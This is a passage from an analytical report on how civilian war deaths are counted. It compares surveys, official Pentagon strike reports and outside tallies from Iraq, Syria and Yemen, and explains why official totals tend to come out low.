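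The evidence against the 2006 estimate is strong, but Spagat overstates how well the other sources agree. The Iraq Family Health Survey's figure was about 73,000 before its researchers adjusted it upward twice, first for deaths that families had not reported and then for dangerous areas that interviewers could not visit. They chose the size of the second adjustment partly by comparing Baghdad's share of deaths with Iraq Body Count's data, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on that database. Depending on whether the adjustments are right, Iraq Body Count was either about complete or missed half of the deaths.

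Anyone checking a survey should therefore ask how many clusters it visited, how the interviewers chose households, and whether outsiders can examine the data. The Gaza survey is much better on these points. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, visited 200 clusters, and published their data and code.

### Why the totals rarely identify the attacker

These methods estimate how many people died in a war. They rarely show which strike killed a given person or which force carried it out, and almost never show whether an AI system was involved.

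Surveys contain too few deaths for such detail. In the university survey of Iraq, *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013), respondents reported 72 violent deaths in their households and named a responsible party for 59. If they had blamed one force for 20 of those 59, its estimated share would be 34 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 46 percent even before allowing for clustering. Respondents may also be wrong about who fired. The Gaza interviewers asked whether someone had died in or because of the fighting but did not record where, so nobody can connect those deaths to particular strikes.

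Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate the deaths caused by different armed forces separately, as researchers did in Peru. Separate estimates mattered there because human rights groups tended to miss people killed by the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, and to record more of the army's victims. But about 10 percent of the records did not name a perpetrator, so the researchers needed further assumptions to assign those deaths.

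Relatives or hospitals can sometimes link a death to a particular strike, but researchers would still need the strike records to estimate deaths separately for strikes with and without AI.

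## Comparing official counts with evidence from strike sites

Militaries count civilian deaths strike by strike, so anyone checking an official figure has to compare individual incidents. For American operations, the main official source is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties, which Section 1057 of a 2018 defence law requires. The report gives the date, place and toll of each strike in which the military accepts that it killed or injured civilians.

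### Matching two lists of strikes

Two entries probably describe the same strike if their dates, coordinates and targets agree. Each of these needs some tolerance.

Dates can differ by a day when a strike happens around midnight. Airwars puts the start of an American attack on Ras Isa, a fuel port in Yemen, at about 9:30 p.m. on 17 April 2025. *US strike on Ras Isa immediately impacts Yemen's civilians, not Houthis* (AlTaher, 2025) puts the attack on Friday morning, the 18th. The bombing also stopped and resumed that night, killing rescuers, so one list might show one incident and another two. The Yemen Data Project, which has recorded air raids on the country since 2015, treats all strikes on one spot within about an hour as one raid.

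Airwars grades its locations by precision, from an exact point to a whole province. Only the more precise locations are enough to identify a single strike in a heavily bombed town.

The two sides may also describe the same target differently. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four people. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with two journalists who investigated the attack, reports that the coalition described the target as a car bomb factory in a video it posted, but as an Islamic State headquarters in its internal records. A search of either source for a strike on a family home would therefore have found nothing.

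According to the Department of War, military reviewers look for American operations within a suitable time and distance of a reported harm. If they find none, they may recommend ending the review; otherwise, they assess whether the operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Outside checkers can sort the incidents into four groups after matching as many as they can.

| Group | Meaning | Example |
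|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The military agrees that its strike probably harmed civilians | Ras Isa, 2025 |
| Rejected | The military reviewed the report and did not accept it | Five reports closed by US Africa Command in 2024 |
| Never assessed | The military has not finished, or has not started, a review | 15 incidents in Yemen in 2025 |
| Unknown to outsiders | Only the military has recorded the incident | Possibly a child's death at a classified weapons range in Syria in 2024, which US and partner forces reported themselves |

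Militaries reject some reports only because they cannot match them to a strike. In four of the five cases that Africa Command closed in 2024, it could not connect the report with any strike, according to the Department of War. In the fifth, it found a strike but thought American forces were unlikely to have caused the harm. A failed match may mean that someone else bombed the site, but it may also mean that the report had the wrong date or that the military's log was incomplete.

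Better coordinates can help establish whose strike hit a site, but may leave most of a dispute over the toll unresolved. Airwars staff write in Responsible Statecraft that the coalition asked them for the locations of a group of alleged incidents in its campaign against Islamic State. They sent exact coordinates for most and the neighbourhood for the rest, along with annotated satellite images. The coalition searched its strike database, found three strikes that matched and accepted that two of them had harmed civilians. But it accepted only one death and one injury, whereas local people had alleged 10 to 20 deaths.

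The last step is to compare the deaths within each matched incident. The gap between the two totals then splits into parts:

outside total − official total = deaths in incidents that only outsiders count + net difference within shared incidents − deaths in incidents that only the military counts

A large first term means the military has not accepted some incidents at all, while a large second term means the two sides disagree about what happened in the same strike. To examine that disagreement, a checker would have to go back to the names, hospital lists and video.

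### Khan and Gopal's survey in Iraq

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, the journalists in the Airwars interview, started from bomb damage instead of a list of reported incidents. Between April 2016 and June 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State lost the territory. The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017) reports their findings.

The work centered on a sample of 103 strikes in three areas that Islamic State had held: downtown Qaiyara, Shura and the Aden district of East Mosul. Khan said in PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign* that they looked at every airstrike in each area. This let them calculate the share of strikes that killed civilians, which can't be calculated from a list of complaints.

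The investigators went street by street and compared satellite images from before and after the fighting to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They excluded houses that people had demolished in revenge after Islamic State fled. At the sites, they interviewed neighbours and survivors and dug for bomb fragments and signs that fighters had used the building. They also checked each alleged civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

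The Iraqi air force was bombing the same areas, so the journalists gave the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 strikes to the coalition's analysts at an air base in Qatar. The article's breakdown of the results also appears in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018).

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
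| Whole sample | 103 | About one in five | 75 |
| Within 600 metres of a strike in the coalition's log | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| Rated "probable" coalition strikes by its analysts | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |

According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. A rate of one in five is about 31 times as high. This ratio compares shares of strikes, but the introduction to the Airwars interview wrongly applies it to the number of deaths. A ratio of deaths can't be calculated for the three areas because the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths there.

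A matching radius of 600 metres covers 144 times the area of a 50-metre radius, and the coalition had logged about 450 strikes "near Qayyarah" alone, so some of the 65 matches are probably wrong. But the share of deadly strikes is about the same in all three rows, so misattribution is unlikely to explain the gap. The strictest row has only 30 strikes. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the deadly share would run from about 10 to 37 percent, and even the bottom of that range is about 15 times the coalition's rate.

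It is harder to say whether the rate holds for the rest of Iraq, and Khan and Gopal give several reasons it might be too low. The sample left out West Mosul, where the fighting was worse for civilians, and all 103 strikes took place before a December 2016 rule change let more commanders call in attacks. A tribe friendly to the Americans lived in the area, so the coalition probably had better informants there than in Anbar province. Most civilians had left Shura before the heaviest bombing. Families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the survey missed any children they had lost.

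The rate might also be too high, because the survey covered built-up places, whereas the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many on vehicles and fighting positions in open country. Applying one in five to all of them would give 2,800 deadly strikes, which the evidence doesn't support. But even if only a tenth of the strikes hit places like those surveyed and the others never killed a civilian, there would still be 280 deadly strikes, about three times the coalition's 89. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the official rate was too low, but much weaker evidence of the true rate for the country.

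More than a month before publication, the journalists sent the coalition names, photographs, satellite images and witnesses' contact details for every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike. Three weeks after publication, the coalition had neither confirmed nor denied any of the alleged deaths.

Amnesty International and Airwars combined site visits with a database of local reports to count civilian deaths in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition bombed heavily from June to October 2017. In April 2019 they announced that coalition attacks there had killed more than 1,600 civilians. The coalition had accepted 159 deaths at that point. The tenfold gap is serious, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths the coalition had not accepted were examined and rejected, and how many were never assessed.

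### Yemen in 2025

The newest official figures allow a much fuller comparison. From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in Operation Rough Rider. The Pentagon sent Congress its civilian casualty report for 2025 in August 2026, months late, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Jack Reed's office. Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Pentagon had acknowledged that the campaign killed civilians.

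The Pentagon counted 153 civilian deaths for 2025, all from three strikes that also injured 243 people. As of 1 February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents that non-governmental organisations had reported.

Most outside counts are higher. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025), and the Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238, with 467 injuries. Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organisation, counted 208 deaths and 341 injuries in Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). Its team visited several of the sites and did 59 interviews for a study that also covered earlier American strikes.

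The Airwars count is the easiest to compare, because the group publishes a page for each incident. The table uses those pages and Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen*. The figure for "all other strikes" is Airwars' total minus its minimums for the three accepted strikes.

| Civilians killed | Department of War | Airwars | Difference at Airwars' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3–4 | −2 |
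| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 84–90 | +4 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| All other strikes | None accepted, 15 incidents pending | At least 69 | +69 |
| Total | 153 | At least 224 | +71 |

The two totals differ by 71 deaths, 69 of them in incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted. For the three strikes included in both totals, the counts differ by only two deaths.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* reports that Mwatana counted 80 deaths at the port and 68 at the migrant detention centre in Saada, the same as the Pentagon. Mwatana's total is 55 higher than the official one, so the whole difference must come from other strikes. The Yemen Data Project's total is 85 higher than the official one, and the port accounts for only 4 of that difference.

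At Ras Isa, Airwars identified 84 victims by name, mostly from tributes that relatives and colleagues posted online. The Pentagon's figure of 80 looks like an earlier count, since the Yemen Data Project also started at 80, according to *Trump’s Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week* (2025). The count may have risen because some bodies had burned beyond recognition and at least one fireman seems to have died later in hospital.

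In Sanaa, the official toll of five is higher than Airwars' minimum of three. The Pentagon gives only the city and the date, but the strike is probably the one Airwars recorded on the home of a tribal leader, Sheikh Saleh al-Suhaili. Local sources said four of his children were killed. Airwars left one adult son out of its minimum because sources disagreed over whether he belonged to the Houthis. The Pentagon's fifth victim may have died later, since the sheikh and his wife were in critical condition, or may be known only from American intelligence.

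The official report also contains a mistake that a checker could easily copy. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. Only the table's figures add up to the totals of 153 and 243.

### What the pending cases can and can't explain

The 15 pending incidents could account for all 69 deaths in the remaining gap if they averaged 4.6 deaths each, but outsiders can't check this because the Pentagon has not published the incidents' dates or locations. For example, a strike on four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa on 27 April 2025 killed 11 to 13 civilians by Airwars' count, including at least eight children. It isn't one of the three accepted strikes, and outsiders can't tell whether it is one of the 15.

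The incident counts suggest that some strikes are missing from the official list. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Calling for Investigation, Accountability, and Redress and Reparation* documents 39 strikes in the campaign, while the Pentagon has accepted 3 incidents and is assessing 15. If both sides count incidents the same way, at least 21 of Mwatana's strikes are neither accepted nor pending. Central Command may have rejected them, failed to match them with its records or never opened a file. Some strikes may also have damaged buildings without hurting anyone, and one official "incident" may include several strikes.

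The outcomes of pending cases can also go unreported. In early 2025 Central Command was assessing eight reports about its strikes in Yemen during 2024. The Pentagon's next annual report didn't give the outcome of any of them. Earlier, Mwatana for Human Rights and Columbia's Human Rights Clinic had submitted evidence on 12 American operations from 2017 to 2019, in which Mwatana had counted at least 38 civilian deaths. In April 2021 Central Command accepted only one new death and repeated its earlier acknowledgement of 12, according to Mwatana's *Reports of Pentagon Admitting Killing and Injuring Dozens of Civilians in Yemen* (2026).

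Some reports of civilian deaths are accepted only years later. The report for 2025 adds eight deaths from an operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, and the death of a teenager in a Somali strike that April. In the Somali case, Africa Command reviewed the footage again after civil society groups sent it new information. The official count for a year can therefore keep changing long after that year ends. Two officials told The Intercept that the Yemen backlog made them doubt the military's ability to handle the far larger number of cases from Iran. One of them expected the backlog to last several years.

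### What agreement says about the outside counts

The Pentagon has strike logs, imagery and intelligence that Airwars and the Yemen Data Project lack. It confirmed from its own records that American forces carried out the three strikes, and it agreed that the victims included many civilians. Outsiders had already reached both conclusions from social media posts, photographs and local news.

The agreement on the number of dead is weaker evidence, because the Pentagon may have taken its figures from the same reports as everyone else. For all three strikes, it conducted no site visits or witness interviews and used open-source reports alongside its intelligence. Its figure of 171 injured at Ras Isa is the one Houthi authorities gave soon after the attack, as AlTaher reported. For Saada, its figures of 68 killed and 47 injured match those the Yemen Data Project (2025) posted the day after the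 strike. These add up to 115, the number of people believed to be in the detention centre, so the original source may have counted everyone who survived as injured.

Mwatana's death tolls are a better check because its investigators used interviews and documents such as death certificates. They counted 80 deaths at the port, slightly below Airwars' 84, which supports a toll of about that size.

The Pentagon can't easily dismiss all outside counts as Houthi propaganda, because it has accepted similar tolls for the strikes that make up more than two-thirds of Airwars' minimum count. If it rejects a report of another incident based on the same kinds of sources, it should give a reason specific to that incident, such as a log showing no strike nearby or evidence that the victims were fighters.

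The match is less informative about smaller incidents, which leave fewer names and photographs. For the American and British campaign of January 2024 to January 2025, the Yemen Data Project counted 21 civilian deaths, while Mwatana documented five deaths caused by the United States over a slightly longer period. The Yemen Data Project also warns that it has fewer and fewer sources from Houthi territory that are not aligned with the Houthis. It tries to offset this by using the lowest reported toll unless human rights groups on the ground have verified another figure.

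Houthi claims about casualties need caution. In PBS's *U.S. strikes Yemen oil port in deadly escalation of Trump's campaign*, the Yemen analyst Mohammed al-Basha discusses a strike that may have killed about 70 fighters. The Houthis said it hit a tribal gathering, but they released no footage and named none of the dead. Al-Basha took this as a strong sign that the dead were not civilians. At Ras Isa, by contrast, dozens of families and colleagues published names, photographs and occupations within days.

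Outside counts can also be too low. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* cites ACLED's count of 131 civilian deaths for the campaign, 22 fewer than the Pentagon accepts for three strikes alone. ACLED must have missed some of those deaths, used lower early tolls or classified some of the victims differently.

The 15 pending cases will be a harder test of the outside method because they are probably smaller and Airwars published many of its counts before the Pentagon reached a decision. The test will be possible only if the Pentagon releases the date, location and outcome of each case, including the ones it rejects.

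## Why official counts come out low

In Yemen, the official count was lower than most outside counts mainly because the Pentagon had not accepted most of the incidents that outsiders recorded. A death enters an official total only after the case passes several steps, and true cases can drop out at each one, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied.

### From a death to the official total

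Congress required an outside review of how the US military handles civilian casualties, and the Pentagon paid the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to do it. The resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), describes the usual procedure. A case begins when a pilot or analyst notices possible civilian harm, or when a resident, journalist or aid group reports it. Staff then look for a matching American strike. If they find one, they collect video, strike logs and other records and apply the "more likely than not" test. A commander may also order a longer investigation into what went wrong.

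Suppose that a military's strikes kill five civilians in each of 100 incidents. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Why a true case drops out | Incidents left | Deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Bodies lie under rubble, or the crew takes the dead for fighters | 80 | 400 |
| Someone reports it | Witnesses are afraid, or don't know whom to tell | 60 | 300 |
| Staff match it to a logged strike | The report has the wrong date, or the log is incomplete | 36 | 180 |
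| Staff find enough evidence to judge | Nobody kept the video, or it shows only a roof | 24 | 120 |
| The case meets the standard of proof | Reviewers want to see a body before they accept a death | 18 | 90 |
| Staff assign a number | They count three of the five dead in each incident | 18 | 54 |

The official total is 54 deaths out of 500, or about 11 percent, even though no one lied and no single step removed more than half of the deaths that reached it. Of the 446 missing deaths, 200 were in incidents that nobody reported, 120 in incidents that staff could not match, 90 in incidents that staff did not accept, and 36 in incidents that staff accepted but undercounted.

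Fixing one step would still leave the official count too low. If staff matched all 60 reports but still accepted only half of the matched cases, the count would rise only to 90. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure from the official one because they don't know how much is lost at each step.

### What overhead video misses

Every incident in the example is the same size, but the military is more likely to miss large ones. In 2018 the US military's Joint Staff reviewed 191 incidents in Iraq and Syria in which the military had acknowledged harming civilians. Military sources had identified all but 23 of them. But outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties the military counted from 2015 to 2017. If both figures cover the same incidents, the 23 had on average about ten times as many casualties as the rest.

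McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources are good at detecting a few deaths in the open or in a vehicle, but poor at detecting deaths inside buildings, where tolls are usually higher. Cameras cannot see through roofs, even collapsed ones. In March 2017, a coalition strike in west Mosul killed 101 civilians who were sheltering at the bottom of a building. The military inspected that site twice, but such visits were rare in the campaign against Islamic State. Long observation before a strike doesn't solve the problem. War on the Rocks' *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes* describes a January 2015 strike that killed an American and an Italian hostage whom persistent surveillance had not detected.

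Larry Lewis, a military operations analyst who co-wrote the RAND report, has studied this problem since the war in Afghanistan. The report cites a comparison from Afghanistan in 2010 between assessments based on aerial video and later investigations on the ground. In 19 of 21 cases, ground investigators found civilian casualties that had been missed in the video assessment.

This is strong evidence that video showing no civilian harm proves little, but it doesn't show that video misses 90 percent of all civilian casualties. There were only 21 cases, and they probably weren't typical, because the military had some reason to send investigators to those sites. It may have had less need to send them when the video already showed dead civilians.

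Sewall and Lewis's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which the US military has since declassified, recommends checks by troops on the ground. Some units photographed the site, took statements from residents and collected physical evidence. Others often skipped the check because it would have exposed them to attack. A few held their fire if they could not inspect the site afterwards, partly because the enemy could make claims they could not rebut.

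Video is even less help if the crew has mistaken civilians for fighters. In July 2008 American aircraft attacked a group walking to a wedding in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan. The military believed it had killed fighters, and a spokesman denied that any civilians had been harmed. The military acknowledged the civilian deaths only after local people identified the bodies. An American inquiry then confirmed dozens of civilian casualties.

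If having troops on the ground makes official counts more complete, those counts should be closer to outside ones where a military has more troops. The figures for 2019 fit this, since the United States had more troops in Afghanistan than in Syria. In Afghanistan the Pentagon counted 108 civilian deaths from American operations, 19 percent of the 559 counted by the UN mission. In Syria it counted 21, between 2 and 4 percent of outside estimates, which ranged from 490 to 1,118. But two countries are too few to establish the cause, and the outside groups used different methods in the two countries.

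Lewis later applied the Afghan findings to the drone campaign in Pakistan, where the United States had no ground force to check the results of strikes. He concluded that official estimates "could reasonably be too low", according to *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a summary by CNA, the research organisation where he worked. According to a critique on Just Security, a law and policy site, the checks after those strikes were secret, so it was unclear whether Lewis knew how officials verified deaths, and he overcounted by treating everyone of unknown status as a civilian. Both objections are fair, but neither affects the evidence from Afghanistan.

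### Missing records and a higher bar

The matching step depends on the military's own logs. In the campaign against Islamic State, some units typed strikes into the log by hand. Some staff who assessed civilian casualties could not access the classified network that held the official damage assessments. When the command replaced its video archive, an official had to fly to another country for a copy of the old one. One operator told the RAND researchers, "I know from experience that data is missing ..."

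Staff had the most trouble with strikes in defence of troops under fire, which lacked the intelligence file and estimate of civilian harm that a planned strike has. Even when records existed, assembling them took a lot of work. After one intense period in Iraq, ten people worked full-time to reconstruct three days of coalition strikes.

The standard of proof, "more likely than not", should make up for some of this, since Pentagon officials told the researchers that it means a probability of 51 percent. But for strikes on buildings, reviewers often rejected a report when the military's own images showed no dead civilians, even though the images could not have shown people under a roof.

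In March 2017, American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed 30 Islamic State fighters were using. The first assessment found reports of civilian deaths not credible because no military photo or video confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission later interviewed local people, including family members, about the strike. RAND found the same pattern in other cases where the military had attacked the place in question and its information neither confirmed nor ruled out civilian deaths.

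Journalists who read the assessments reached a similar conclusion. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) found that the military had dismissed many allegations "with scant evaluation". At the time, the official count for Iraq and Syria was 1,417 civilian deaths. The military replied that it investigates "each credible instance", but the dispute was about how it decided which reports were credible.

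RAND's evidence is more persuasive because the Pentagon paid for the study and gave the researchers its assessment files, though it is not fully independent of Lewis's earlier work. The researchers recommended that the military publish a range of estimates, which would let it count probable deaths without claiming certainty.

### Reasons not to find more

Everything described so far could lower the count without anyone intending it. Militaries have motives to keep the count low, but there is much less evidence that those motives change the numbers.

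Officers' concern for their careers may be one reason official counts come out low. McNerney and colleagues found that investigations carry a stigma of wrongdoing, and that staff usually ask the unit that carried out a strike to supply information for the assessment. Some officers may therefore prefer not to find a death that might damage their careers, but these findings don't show that anyone hid one. However, the risk of punishment may be small. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, a decision Lewis discussed in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*.

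Legal exposure should matter less than many people assume, because a civilian death is not in itself a violation of the law of war. Margulies explains in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that an officer who relied on poor video or mistaken intelligence may have acted lawfully, even if better equipment would have prevented the death. But admitting a death could help a prosecutor or a claimant, so lawyers may well advise caution.

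Compensation can encourage a military to admit harm. In the First World War, General Pershing, who commanded American forces in Europe, asked for a system to pay French civilians, because not responding "injures our reputation". In Afghanistan, coalition forces made payments without accepting legal liability, and the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* treats them as a way to keep the goodwill of the Afghan people and government. That incentive is probably weaker in an air campaign, when the attacker has no troops living among the people it bombs.

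In Afghanistan, alliance politics encouraged the coalition to count civilian deaths, because the Afghan government's complaints about them threatened the coalition's freedom to operate. In 2008 the coalition set up a cell to track civilian casualties. *Calibrating Violence*, a study of that cell and its successor, argues that officials used the data to reduce harm where they could and to rationalise it where they could not. If so, even a careful count served the war effort. Other alliances may discourage counting, for example if admitting civilian deaths would embarrass a country that hosts American bases.

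Contractors profit if buyers believe that their software protects civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Palantir, which makes the main software platform for Project Maven, used an AI trade show in Washington to demonstrate a tool for spotting civilians near proposed targets. The demonstration is evidence of marketing, but any claim that a contractor has influenced an official death toll would be speculation.

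Militaries lose nothing by not looking for civilian deaths, which is the simplest incentive behind low counts. Once a mission is over, intelligence staff turn to the next target unless someone reports harm. A military that has not looked can truthfully say that it has no indication of civilian deaths, as Cooper did about the schools in Iran. There is good evidence that the Pentagon has reduced its capacity to look, but it is less clear whether its leaders did so to keep the count down. According to ProPublica, current and former staff said the department scrapped the civilian harm programme because it did not fit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", an explanation that doesn't require any plan to hide deaths.

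### The inspector general's findings

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan that would have fixed many of the weaknesses RAND described. Its 11 objectives and 133 actions were due by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven, according to the body of the report, or six, according to an appendix.

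That month, the Army Secretary and the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office separately proposed closing or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on avoiding and assessing civilian harm. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army ended funding for a database that would have stored incident reports in a standard format from October 2025.

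The military has also cut the staff who do this work. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by an employee of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, says that the military had hired more than 160 people for it by the end of 2024 and has since cut about 90 percent of them. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, about a sixth of the $72.8 million that the Pentagon had estimated the plan would need. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites the centre's own unreleased report, which says its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Cooper confirmed that CENTCOM's team has gone from ten people to one.

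The cuts affect the military's ability to receive reports of civilian harm as well as later steps in the process. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, the responsible headquarters, but found that the command had no way to receive such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the centre, although officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents.

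The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law, which is stronger than the inspector general's wording. The inspector general's report recommends a plan to ensure compliance.

Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, partially agreed with that recommendation but saw no need for such a plan. He argued that the department complied with one law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties, and with the other because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the laws also set duties for the official and the centre. The inspector general seems right, since an office with a few employees and no tools could pass Colby's test. Colby also said that the policy should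 reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that a review of it would finish by the end of 2026.

The Joint Staff said the military still met its legal duties, and it disputed several criticisms of the steering committee. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had provided no new evidence, and left all the recommendations open. The centre's former head of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. He lost his job in the cuts, so he has a personal stake, but he also knows the work.

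The cuts cannot explain why earlier counts were low, because the RAND study and the Times investigation came years before them. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and weak oversight by the steering committee, both of which began under the previous administration. In 2021 the same office warned that CENTCOM's reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. The cuts will probably make the undercount worse, because fewer people will have to handle many more allegations from Iran.

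### Reasons to exaggerate

Armed groups and governments under attack can gain from a high civilian toll, which can win sympathy abroad, anger the local population and put pressure on the attacker to stop. They may also describe dead fighters as civilians to hide their losses. Payments to bereaved families could tempt people to add names to casualty lists, although that is an inference.

In May 2009, American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province, Afghanistan, during a battle with the Taliban. The Afghan government put civilian deaths as high as 140, while American estimates ranged from 20 to 30, according to *Petraeus* (Kruzel, 2009). A CENTCOM inquiry found at least 26 civilian casualties, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Afghan government was an American ally, but it also had to answer to voters angry about airstrikes. The inquiry's figure was a minimum, so it doesn't prove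 that the Afghan government's count was false.

American officials at first suspected that reports of civilian deaths at Farah were enemy propaganda. The top American commander said that the Taliban claimed civilian casualties at every event, and another general suggested that the Taliban had killed families with grenades and put their bodies on display. The inquiry confirmed that American airstrikes had killed civilians. The officials' suspicion justified investigating the reports but not dismissing them.

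Local sources may overcount casualties in the same case that an official inquiry undercounts them. According to Small Wars Journal, local sources reported up to 55 civilian casualties after airstrikes in Kunduz in 2017, the UN mission found 10, and an American inquiry found no evidence of any. If the UN was right, the highest local figure was more than five times the true number, and the American inquiry missed every civilian casualty.

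False reports also make a military's record harder to judge. Suppose an armed group adds 30 invented incidents to the 60 true reports in the example, and the military correctly rejects all 30. Its acceptance rate falls from 30 percent to 20 percent (18 of 90 reports), but it still misses the same 42 true cases. A low acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that a military is dismissing real deaths, and a checker has to look at why it rejected individual cases.

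The same kinds of evidence can reveal both overcounts and undercounts. In Afghanistan, some units used fingerprints and other forensic evidence to check whether a dead man had planted bombs. Victims' names and access to the site help investigators identify invented deaths, and strike logs and video help them find deaths that were missed. Outsiders can often get names but rarely logs, so they can more easily catch an armed group's exaggerations than a military's omissions.

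### More strikes for each analyst

AI targeting systems let a force find and approve targets faster. Unless the number of reviewers grows as well, each strike will get less attention afterwards. Suppose ten analysts each work 20 days a month and divide all the strikes among themselves for review. If there are 100 strikes a month, each strike can get two days of one analyst's time. If AI helps raise the number to 1,000, each can get about an hour and a half.

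Review teams mainly examine strikes that someone has questioned, so the total number of strikes overstates their workload, but a faster campaign usually produces more allegations too. Matching reports to strikes also becomes harder, because several strikes close together in place and time may fit the same report. Fewer analysts watch each site after an attack, so the military may notice fewer deaths itself and depend more on outsiders to report them.

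David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects many of them to be far from civilians, which would reduce the number of civilian harm cases. RAND found that the commands planning for such wars were not prepared to deal with civilian harm.

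AI could also speed up the reviews. Software could search hours of video, compare allegations with strike logs and read local posts in languages that analysts don't know. In an Army exercise, according to the centre's unreleased report, an AI assistant cut the time to produce assessments of the civilian environment by 97 percent. Those assessments help staff during operations by describing where civilians live and what they depend on. But they don't establish whom a strike killed, and the reported figure doesn't measure accuracy.

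Palantir's tool has a similar limit. It searches for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites within a chosen distance of a proposed target, using lists that the military selects. One of these lists, the global no-strike list, can be out of date. Such a search may prevent a mistaken attack, but reviewers can't use it afterwards to find out who was in the building.

An automated review could repeat the original mistake if it relied on the same video and label that led to the strike. Software that closed 1,000 cases because the video showed no bodies would worsen the problem RAND identified. It would be more useful if it flagged every strike on an occupied building as unresolved until someone had checked with people on the ground.

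## Obtaining the records that governments hold

The Pentagon gave RAND's researchers its files on civilian deaths, but The New York Times had to sue for the ones it used. Most journalists, lawyers and bereaved families are not given files either. The table gives an example of each way to get records, or at least findings, when a government does not want to release its files.

| Route | Example | Delay after the events | What came out | What stayed secret |
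|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request and lawsuit | Pentagon assessments for Iraq and Syria | 4 to 7 years | More than 1,300 case files | Passages the military blacked out |
| Reporting law | Pentagon report on Yemen in 2025 | About 16 months | Date, place and toll of three strikes | Details of 15 pending cases |
| Inspector general | Audit of the Pentagon's civilian harm plan | About 15 months after the cuts began | Which reforms had stalled | Files on individual strikes |
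| Government commission | Dutch strike on Hawija, Iraq | Nearly 10 years | How officers approved and reported the strike | Intelligence that allies had not shared |
| Leak | Israeli database of fighters | 3 months | Totals | Names and the intelligence behind them |
| Contract documents | Pentagon notice of a Maven contract | None | Supplier and price | How well the software works |
| International investigation | UN mission on Iran | 6 to 7 months | Findings from interviews, images and weapons analysis | All American strike records |

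Of these examples, only the lawsuit and the commission gave outsiders detailed files on individual strikes, and both took years.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency may withhold classified material, private details and some internal advice. A requester who objects can sue, and judges can order a release, but they usually defer to officials who swear that it would harm national security.

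In March 2017, Azmat Khan, who surveyed strike sites in northern Iraq with Anand Gopal, began requesting the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties. The Times later sued the Defense Department and CENTCOM for them, and in December 2021 it began publishing its findings and the files. The files contain more than 1,300 assessments covering Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

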